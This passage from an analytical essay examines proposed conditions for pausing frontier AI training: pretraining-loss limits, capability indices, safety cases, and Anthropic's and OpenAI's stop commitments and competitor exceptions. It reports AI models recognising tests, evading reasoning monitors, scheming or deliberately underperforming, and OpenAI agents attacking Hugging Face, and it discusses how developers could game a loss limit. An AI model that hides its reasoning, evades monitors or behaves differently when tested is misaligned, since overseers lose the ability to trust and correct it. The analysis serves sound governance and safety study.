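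The proposal is a conditional standard, but its most important terms are missing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki set no first limit or date. OpenAI's released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 0.761, and its unreleased model scores 0.732, which is 0.029 lower. A limit of 0.70 would be another 0.032 below that, so it might stop the company after roughly one more improvement of the same size.

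Pachocki's milestone is only an example, and he gives no test for deciding whether a new kind of monitor works well enough. He also does not say who would judge compliance, a gap noted in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Until companies specify these terms, they can all endorse the idea without having to stop anything.

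### Comparing companies

Applying the same loss limit to every developer requires comparable figures, and loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose one developer's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, produces tokens that average four characters, and a competitor's produces tokens that average three. If both companies' models have a loss of 0.2 per character, they predict text equally well, but the first has a loss of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 per token and the second has 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If developers had to stop training when loss fell below 0.7 per token, only the second would have to stop. It could get back above the limit by switching to longer tokens.

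Dividing each loss by the average number of characters per token gives 0.2 for both models. Researchers often divide by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text, because bytes work for any language or programming code. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested using bits per byte for comparisons between companies. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model directly with OpenAI's because they use the same tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test data. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

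The same problem may affect OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If the new tokens were longer, the loss per token would have risen and hidden some of the progress between the two models.

Converting losses to a per-byte measure does not make them comparable when companies test on different texts. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model of November 2026. These values are much lower than OpenAI's, but Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Both curves fall faster in 2026. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily prepare a shared test set. It would have to cover more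 than code, since a model can be strong in other areas but predict code badly. Pachocki acknowledges that this is true of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

### Progress that loss does not register

Pretraining loss does not reflect anything a developer adds to a model after pretraining, which Pachocki lists among the weaknesses of his measure. Kaplan showed how large this omission can be by comparing OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In the table below, o1 and o3 are models that OpenAI trained with RL to reason at length.

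| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

These figures are a strong argument against using loss alone, though Pachocki has a partial answer. He treats loss as a sign of what later training could draw out of a model. GPT-4.5 might have become stronger than o3 with similar RL, in which case a limit on loss would have been right to catch it first. But this does not address o3, which gained 22 points over GPT-4o while its loss barely changed. To catch such a model, any common standard would need one of the "other measurements" Pachocki mentions.

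Larsen and colleagues think that later training alone could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human. Such a system could probably help build still more capable models without breaking the limit on loss. They do not reject the proposal on this ground, because an incomplete limit would still slow one source of progress, and companies could add restrictions on later training once they had agreed on a first standard. Companies might instead treat a limit on pretraining as sufficient, but Larsen and colleagues think the benefit of having a standard at all probably outweighs this risk.

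### Making a good model look worse

Companies normally want their models to score well, but under a limit on loss they would gain from a bad score, provided that the finished product stayed just as good. In a deliberately crude example from Larsen and colleagues, a developer builds an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, and since the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite.

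An inspector would spot that immediately, but Kaplan describes less obvious methods. A developer could change how it shrinks the adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, or train the model partly for something other than predicting the next token. Either might worsen the loss without weakening the model produced by RL. Companies might make such choices without intending to cheat, because customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss and a worse one costs almost nothing. Making a model do worse on an index of useful abilities would cost more, because the developer would have to sell a weaker product or misreport the results, and auditors could detect misreporting more easily.

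Even a small distortion could matter, because OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss only four per cent lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's. A change that raised its loss by four per cent would cancel out the apparent improvement.

Larsen and colleagues would have technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to recover any abilities the company had hidden. They expect auditors to notice blatant manipulation, and they think the standard could improve over time. What counts as manipulation may still be unclear when a company has a legitimate reason to use another training objective. A limit on loss would therefore need expert inspectors with access to the company's most closely guarded work, which makes it less simple than a single number suggests and so less appealing.

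### Choosing a limit without knowing what lies beyond it

When OpenAI published its figures, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance. Mowshowitz questions how much of the leap in mathematics came from lower loss, since the models were improving in many other ways at the same time.

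This makes it hard to defend any particular limit. A company can explain why a model that helps novices make biological weapons needs protection against theft and misuse, but it cannot explain in the same way why 0.70 is dangerous and 0.72 is not. It also cannot match its safeguards to a specific danger, which may be why Pachocki's milestone concerns general monitoring. He sees the uncertainty as a reason for caution, because companies may not be testing for whatever appears next. Larsen and colleagues already want development to slow, so the lack of an exact danger point does not trouble them. The simple version of the proposal they analyse would bar models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. A government unsure whether to slow development at all would want better evidence for the number.

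Spacing later limits would be difficult too, because equal reductions in loss do not produce equal gains in ability. Some of any text is impossible to predict, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.6 for OpenAI's code, a fall from 1.00 to 0.95 would remove an eighth of the avoidable loss, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring large gains in intelligence.

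Recent data do not clearly show this. METR found on 24 November that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index may be missing some of the gains, or the loss curve may be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

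### Side effects of a limit on pretraining

Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI more dangerous. Developers would probably take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and apply much more RL, and they might move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy training can teach the model to maximise its reward instead of doing what its developers want. Kaplan links flawed environments to some of Anthropic's recent alignment incidents.

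As evidence that better pretraining helps, he compared four models that had gone through the same later training process. Automated audits gave each a score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better:

- Haiku 5.5: 3.19
- Sonnet 5.5: 3.10
- Opus 5.5: 2.79
- Fable 5.2: 2.67

More capable pretrained models scored better. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. It also doesn't directly test his main prediction, which would require giving a small pretrained model more RL than a large one and comparing the results.

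Better pretraining also carries a risk that worries OpenAI. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads this reasoning has less to read. Kaplan concedes this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. He answers that companies can make their monitors more capable too. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, another Chinese account, he thinks stronger monitors can help detect specific misconduct such as escaping a test environment or tampering with an evaluation. That may work for actions that leave a trace, but a better monitor still cannot read reasoning that the model never writes down.

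Larsen and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that researchers could keep discovering better pretraining methods while the limit prevented their companies from using them in a new flagship model. These methods could be stolen or leaked, and a company that broke the agreement could use them to quickly get to where it would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues accept that almost every way of slowing AI creates such a backlog, and they still think the proposal would do more good than harm. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

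### Capability indices

A capability index measures the finished model, including whatever it gained from RL. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so researchers can compare models over time. Because Epoch AI also has data on training compute, it can estimate how much progress came from larger runs and how much from better software. Kaplan wants companies to track such an index together with loss.

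An index depends heavily on the tests it includes. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's use of the index, reports that most benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. Different reasonable selections of benchmarks could also make the model look stronger or weaker. These problems are likely to grow. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Comparisons between companies also need common test settings, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public versions.

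An index score also comes late, because a developer can't test a model properly until the model is finished. A limit on the index could stop the developer from using that model or training a better one, but the model would already exist and someone could steal it. Outsiders who test only released models might also miss a developer's most capable ones. Anthropic's strongest released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, but an unreleased model had already reached 181.8 in September, and another reached 186.3 in November. If the industry had set a limit of 180, Anthropic would have exceeded it, but tests of its released models would not have shown this.

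A loss limit and an index limit could each apply to some models that the other misses. If developers had to stop at a loss of 0.89 or an index score of 145, whichever came first, GPT-4.5 would have reached the limit on loss and o3 the limit on index score. A company could still try to make the loss look worse, but if the finished model performed strongly, that would be evidence of the manipulation.

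Kaplan's own proposal would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved. Companies would also wait before using a new model to develop its successors. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, would test unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting them. The proposal would cover far more than a limit on loss, but someone would have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results, a problem that a single number was supposed to avoid.

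## The safeguards a developer must show before it goes on

A developer that reaches a limit needs to know what would allow it to continue. A standard may list measures the developer must take, such as encrypting the weights. It may instead require an outcome, for instance that criminals cannot steal the weights. Or it may ask the developer for an argument that the next step is safe enough, which reviewers then accept or reject.

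A list of required measures is easy to check, but a company can complete it and still be unsafe. For example, an inspector can confirm that two employees approve every copy of the weights, but that rule wouldn't stop an intruder who copies them through a software flaw. Requiring an outcome, such as preventing theft of the weights, covers that intruder too and leaves the company free to adopt better measures as it finds them. But nobody can directly observe that theft is impossible. A safety argument must explain why the company's measures would stop the thieves it is likely to face. It can take account of new dangers, but how far it can be trusted depends on the reviewers' skill and independence.

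### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's October 2024 policy came closest to listing the required safeguards. Its ASL-3 safeguards consisted of a Security Standard against theft of the weights and a Deployment Standard against misuse. Only the Security Standard was a condition on training, so once Anthropic met it, the company could train more capable models even if its protections against misuse were not ready.

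The earlier level, ASL-2, required security that would probably stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 security had to stop far more capable thieves, though not all of them:

| ASL-3 security should stop | ASL-3 security need not stop |
|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance with new methods of attack |
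| Terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing that can develop new attacks using unknown software flaws |
| Most threats from Anthropic's own employees | Highly sophisticated insiders whom a state has compromised |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | |

Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is plausible for biological weapons, since a state with its own laboratories has little use for help that would greatly improve a novice's chances. It is less plausible for a model that can speed up AI research, which a state might badly want. Anthropic recognized this difference, requiring at least ASL-3 security at its AI-research threshold and expecting to need protection against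 states as well.

To show that it met the Security Standard, Anthropic had to identify likely attackers and how they might reach the model weights, control access, secure the software and hardware it bought from others, and watch for intruders. It also planned independent testing by well-known experts. It cited several documents as guidance, including *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic expected the work to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. An outsider could verify that figure more easily than almost anything else in the standard, but a large security team can still miss weaknesses.

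The Deployment Standard called for several layers of protection, so that one layer could catch what another missed. Anthropic also had to detect and repair breaches quickly, decide which trusted users could have a less restricted model, and make sure the protections still worked when a partner company hosted the model. In the central test, people with realistic access and resources acted as malicious users and attacked the system. To pass, the safeguards had to make it "highly unlikely" that these testers could consistently get help that made them much more able to cause a catastrophe than other available tools would.

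The policy set no number of hours or pass mark for this test. Anthropic explained that the right mark depends on other safeguards. A company that repairs a flaw within an hour can tolerate more flaws than one that takes a month. But without a pass mark, outsiders cannot tell in advance which results would count as failure.

A test of this kind needs support from monitoring and repair because it cannot rule out a low success rate. If testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 failed attempts, the rate could still be 1 per cent. At that rate, about 100 of 10,000 attempts by malicious users might succeed, even if those users were no more skilled than the testers.

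Anthropic noted that the test might be difficult or impossible to pass if it released a model's weights, because users could probably remove the protections by fine-tuning. A standard like ASL-3 therefore nearly rules out open release of any model above the threshold.

Anthropic's staff had to write a Safeguards Report arguing that the company had met the criteria, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether it had. They also had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

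### A required outcome

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies more heavily on an outcome, requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would write a Safeguards Report describing its protections and how it had verified them. The Safety Advisory Group would then assess the remaining risk and could recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections.

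This wording will not go out of date when someone invents a better filter or a new kind of attack. But the framework gives no figure for "sufficiently", so two reviewers could both follow it, read the same report and reach opposite conclusions.

In August 2026, OpenAI decided that it needed to build on the framework and go beyond it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons: OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it looked for that evidence in smaller runs.

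### The parts of a safety case

Such evidence would go into a safety case, the structured argument that Pachocki wants companies to be able to challenge. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* points out that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Each safety case covers a particular context, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, explicitly includes training among the possible contexts.

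A safety case starts from a claim, which the developer breaks into smaller claims that evidence can support. It also states the assumptions that connect the evidence to each claim. Safety engineers call a finding that would undermine the argument a "defeater".

Suppose a company has finished a small RL run and wants to start one ten times larger. Its main claim might be that the larger run will cause no serious harm outside the company before the next review, halfway through. A short case could look like this:

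| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will steal the weights. | Outside experts tried to reach them and failed. | Real thieves are no better than the experts. | A tester gets in, or a stronger attacker starts targeting the company. |
| The model cannot affect systems outside its training environment. | The company's best existing model found no way out. | The new model will not be much better at finding weaknesses. | The new model scores well above the old one on cybersecurity tests. |
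| Monitors will notice serious misconduct. | They caught nearly all the examples that staff planted. | Real misconduct will resemble the planted examples. | Staff discover an incident that the monitors missed. |
| Training does not reward misconduct. | Staff reviewed the tasks and found no worrying trend in the small run. | The larger run will continue the trend. | A new kind of misconduct appears during the run. |

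The developer must also explain in its case how the safeguards combine. Suppose containment has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and monitors would miss one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1 per cent. But a model skilled enough to defeat the containment may also be skilled at avoiding the monitors. If every model that escaped could also avoid the monitors, the chance would be 1 per cent, ten times higher. Layers of protection therefore add less safety than they seem to when the same ability can defeat them all.

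Writing down defeaters in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away bad news. In the example, a high score on a cybersecurity test would suspend permission to train until the company had repeated its containment tests with a stronger model. A plain list of measures would not trigger this suspension, because all the measures would still be in place.

The people who write a safety case usually want to proceed with training, so they may look harder for evidence in favour than for reasons the argument could fail. A long, well-organised document can also make a weak assumption hard to spot. Reviewers need the expertise to find such an assumption and the authority to stop the training run because of it.

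### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026. It proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be hard, since each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody can fully foresee.

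The documentation would cover how the developer trains a model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives some of the details. Developers should check that training tasks do not reward a model for cheating. They should measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this would block further progress. They should keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, so that investigators can trust them after an incident. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model that earns rewards for its reasoning may learn to hide the parts a monitor needs to see.

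Several senior managers would review the case, and each should be able to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The research managers in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This gives the people who most want the run a personal reason to make it safe, but it may also tempt them to play down an incident, which makes the unalterable records more important.

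The guidelines allow for dissent through a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which staff imagine that a project has failed and explain why. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines and thought following all of them would be a great improvement. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power to stop a run did not rest with one level of management. He doubted that all the measures together would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because they rely on listing risks, and a list cannot include a danger that nobody has thought of.

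On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as one part of a wider process. The company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. A deployed model needs wider access to be useful, so the company has to rely more on alignment and on controls built into the product.

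These reviews govern what happens to a model after training. The decision to start a larger run falls within the research stage, where the safety case has to serve as the conditional standard. But the September guidelines cover only RL, so a developer could satisfy them and still begin pretraining a much more capable model. Pachocki's proposed limit on loss would restrict that step.

Other parts of the process also remain unsettled. In September OpenAI was still writing the framework that would codify the guidelines. In November it wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether the protections are sufficient, with oversight from a board committee. That wording does not require anyone to send a particular training run to the group. A veto is also of little use until the people who hold it know what evidence should satisfy them.

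### Why alignment is harder to demonstrate

A company can test protections against misuse by hiring people to attack today's model as a criminal would. Everyone can see whether the attacks succeed. Alignment is harder to test because the developer needs to know how a model behaves when it believes nobody is watching. To justify further training, the developer also needs to know how a more capable model will behave before that model exists.

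Scheming is the most difficult case. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) uses the term for AI systems that hide their true capabilities and objectives and covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. A scheming model that recognises a test would behave well in it, just as an aligned model would, so a good score is consistent with either.

The problem is growing with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, according to the OpenAI system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and its results on most alignment tests were similar to its predecessor's. Mowshowitz takes the similar results as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. We can't tell from the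 scores alone whether he is right, but they are less reassuring than the same scores from a model that rarely noticed a test.

Even an honest model would need a very large number of tests. By the same arithmetic as before, 10,000 test tasks without serious misconduct would not rule out a rate as high as 0.03 per cent, which could mean 3,000 incidents in a training run of ten million tasks. Containment and monitoring might make most of them harmless, so the developer's argument would again depend on those safeguards.

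*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four categories of argument that a developer might use. The simplest is that a model is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. A developer can make this argument without knowing the model's goals, but it fails once the model is capable enough. When Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical future model, it assumed that developers could no longer rule out either a catastrophic capability or the ability to underperform deliberately on tests and undermine monitoring. Developers would then have to argue that their controls would hold or that the model would not try to do harm.

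An attempt at the second argument shows how much it must assume. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns a training method in which AI systems argue against each other and human judgements decide which answers earn a reward. The developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has come close to an equilibrium, a state in which neither side could gain much by changing its strategy.
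- Near that equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small, stated fraction of cases.
- The error rate stays below a limit during deployment, while the system continues to learn.
- A system with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The argument also assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough, which is easier to defend for some uses than for others. A few wrong answers may do little damage when a system helps with research and people check its work, but even a tiny error rate may be too high if a single action could release the weights.

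In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) drew on the older field of safety assurance and found significant limitations in the alignment safety cases that AI researchers had proposed so far. Their criticism matters because AI companies borrow the term "safety case", and some of its authority, from industries with long experience of how their machines fail. AI developers have no comparable experience with a model more capable than any before it.

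Evaluators can already investigate some parts of an alignment argument. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let Apollo Research assess. The claims are that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that models do not do so under demanding tests, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest RL run.

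Apollo's claims complement one another. Evidence about the incentives in training does not depend on whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and records of internal use show how it behaves in real work. But all four claims concern models that OpenAI has already trained. To justify a larger training run, OpenAI would still have to argue that the next model will resemble them.

Written policies have called for this kind of argument without specifying what would make it succeed. In 2024 Anthropic expected to need a "strong affirmative case" about misaligned goals before passing its AI-research threshold. A later version of its policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), required the company to identify the most immediate risks from such goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels, but let the company decide what was acceptable.

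A strict standard would forbid further training until the developer had shown that the next model would be aligned. Because no accepted test can show this, nobody could say how long the halt would last. In 2023, ARC Evals wrote of an indefinite pause in this kind of situation. Those who think a misaligned model could be catastrophic may see such a pause as the purpose of the standard. But a company that expects its competitors to continue training has a strong reason to choose a weaker condition.

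OpenAI currently trains under such a condition. It concedes that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during training, and continues using containment and monitoring. This is a reasonable way to learn about models that those measures can still contain, but it becomes harder to defend as models improve at the skills needed to defeat them.

The company's leaders later supported a similar condition for the whole industry, in line with Pachocki's proposal. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would base permission to pass the first limit mainly on whether people can monitor what a model is doing. Developers can measure this more directly than alignment, for example by planting misconduct and counting how much the monitors catch. But OpenAI finds that monitoring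 gets harder as models become more capable, so even this narrower condition could stop training for a long time if companies set it strictly. Altman and Brockman also argue that a fully aligned system might escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. On that view, a developer that solved alignment would still have to show that people could follow what its next model was doing.

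## The promise to stop, and the exceptions to it

The wording of a promise to stop determines how much it restricts a company. The promise may cover further training or only release, and it may be a duty or only a statement of intent. It also matters who decides that the stop applies and what ends it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also written exceptions for cases where a competitor goes ahead without comparable safeguards.

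### The current wording

The Anthropic column below comes from version 3.0 of its policy, published in February 2026. The OpenAI columns come from its April 2025 framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | A model reaches the AI-research threshold, and either Anthropic is clearly ahead or every competitor at that level has strong safeguards. | A model reaches the High threshold. | A model reaches the Critical threshold. |
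| What stops | Development and deployment, as needed | Deployment | Further development |
| Duty or intention | A duty, but only in the two situations above | A duty, with an exception for competitors' conduct | A duty, with the same exception |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | The same |
| What ends the stop | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, safeguards as good as the competitors', or the loss of Anthropic's lead | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | OpenAI specifies safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and they sufficiently minimise the risk during development. |

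xAI promises less about training than either company, since its policy had no condition for halting development when METR surveyed it in 2025.

Anthropic's duty to delay does not cover its biological thresholds. For those, Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its competitors do, but it does not say that it would stop training if it failed to do so. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, found it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not keep even the promises it makes regardless of competitors.

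OpenAI's rule for Critical models is stricter about training, but the company controls how the halt ends. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read alone, this promise lets development resume once OpenAI has specified them. Another part of the framework also requires the safeguards to work, though OpenAI's leadership decides whether they do.

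In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework, which sets the terms of its promise to stop, before it built a Critical model. It was still rewriting the framework when Astra approached that level in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Exceptions for careless competitors

When ARC Evals set out the idea in 2023, it allowed for a developer that continues past its own limits because its rivals do. It demanded that such a developer say openly that its work was no longer safe. Otherwise, the public might take the continued training as a sign that the danger was under control.

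Anthropic's policy from the same month had a narrower exception. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and AI could help stop it. An ordinary competitor with poor security would not have justified using the exception.

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic broadened this exception in October 2024. The new version could apply if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, paraphrases the remaining conditions. The other developer's actions had to pose a serious risk to the world, so that Anthropic would add little to it. Anthropic might then lower its requirements, but it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including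 its own, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate.

OpenAI added its exception in April 2025. It applies if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements in that area, provided that it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
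- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously, according to Fortune, OpenAI had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The clause allows this change, but OpenAI would still need some safeguards. The clause also covers systems that a rival has built but not released, which would be much harder for OpenAI to confirm.

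These conditions are weaker than they look, because each company judges only the risk it adds. Suppose the first poorly protected model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and each later model adds only 0.2 points because attackers can already get most of the help they want. Four more companies could each truthfully say they had added little, but together they would raise the total from 1 point to 1.8. The requirement to be more protective than the rival does not prevent this. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own considerably and still be more protective.

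Competitors also influence OpenAI's decisions even when it does not invoke the exception. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from comparable models that other companies have deployed. OpenAI does not have to announce how much this affected the result. A rival's careless release could therefore make safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI invoking the exception, which requires a public acknowledgement.

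Companies can also avoid a requirement by rewriting it. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it shortened the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that help with weapons was more likely to reach large numbers of people through a way around the model's filters than through theft of the model by one of the few employees capable of it. That may be right, but the company made the requirement easier to meet just as it came into force. Anthropic's board must approve such changes, but the company doesn't have to publish them until the day they take effect.

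### What Anthropic removed in version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic used that power to make a much broader amendment. It had described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards kept the risk acceptable, but it removed that language in version 3.0. Anthropic still promised certain safeguards, but it would no longer stop whenever it failed to meet the standard it thought safe.

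The company also stopped defining AI Safety Levels for future models. It had never completed the definitions, and had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined in 2023. It withdrew its promise to make an affirmative case about misaligned goals once a model could replace an entry-level researcher. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of dangers, along with cyber operations, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold.

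Many of the stricter requirements survive as recommendations to the whole industry. For each threshold, Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. |
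| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Apply safeguards of that strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response. | Make the same argument about well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by states. |
| Opportunities for AI systems to commit sabotage | Describe the systems' abilities and behaviour, and how the company monitors them. | Make a strong argument that the systems will not use these opportunities to make a later catastrophe much more likely. |
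| Automated research | Fund ambitious security research, keep central logs of critical development work, assess alignment and test safeguards. | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed users, nor the company's own staff, nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe. |

For the most capable models, Anthropic promises to do certain work but recommends that developers achieve a certain result. A company could complete every project in its plan and still be unable to make the strong argument. Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage but does not guarantee that it will. For automated research, it says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

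### The roadmap and the risk reports

Anthropic introduced two public documents to replace some of the pressure that the old promise created. One of them, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic will publish whether it achieves them and will try not to weaken a goal just because it missed it.

One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal method that found ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished on 6 October 2026. Goals like this can lead to useful work without a threat to stop training. But Anthropic sets the goals and grades itself, and missing one would not delay a model.

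The second document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers released models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risk, including those that do large-scale research autonomously. The report must assess the remaining risk and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. If Anthropic finds that a model poses significant risk, it must say so, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

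Anthropic has to do more to rely on this kind of comparison under version 3.0 than under the 2024 exception. It must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision and report what it has done to promote regulation. If the comparison played a major part, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of shareholders that helps to choose the board. Anthropic could still report publicly that AI companies are creating an unacceptable danger, then continue training. That would satisfy ARC Evals' earlier demand for candour but would not reduce the danger unless someone acted on the report.

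### When Anthropic would still delay

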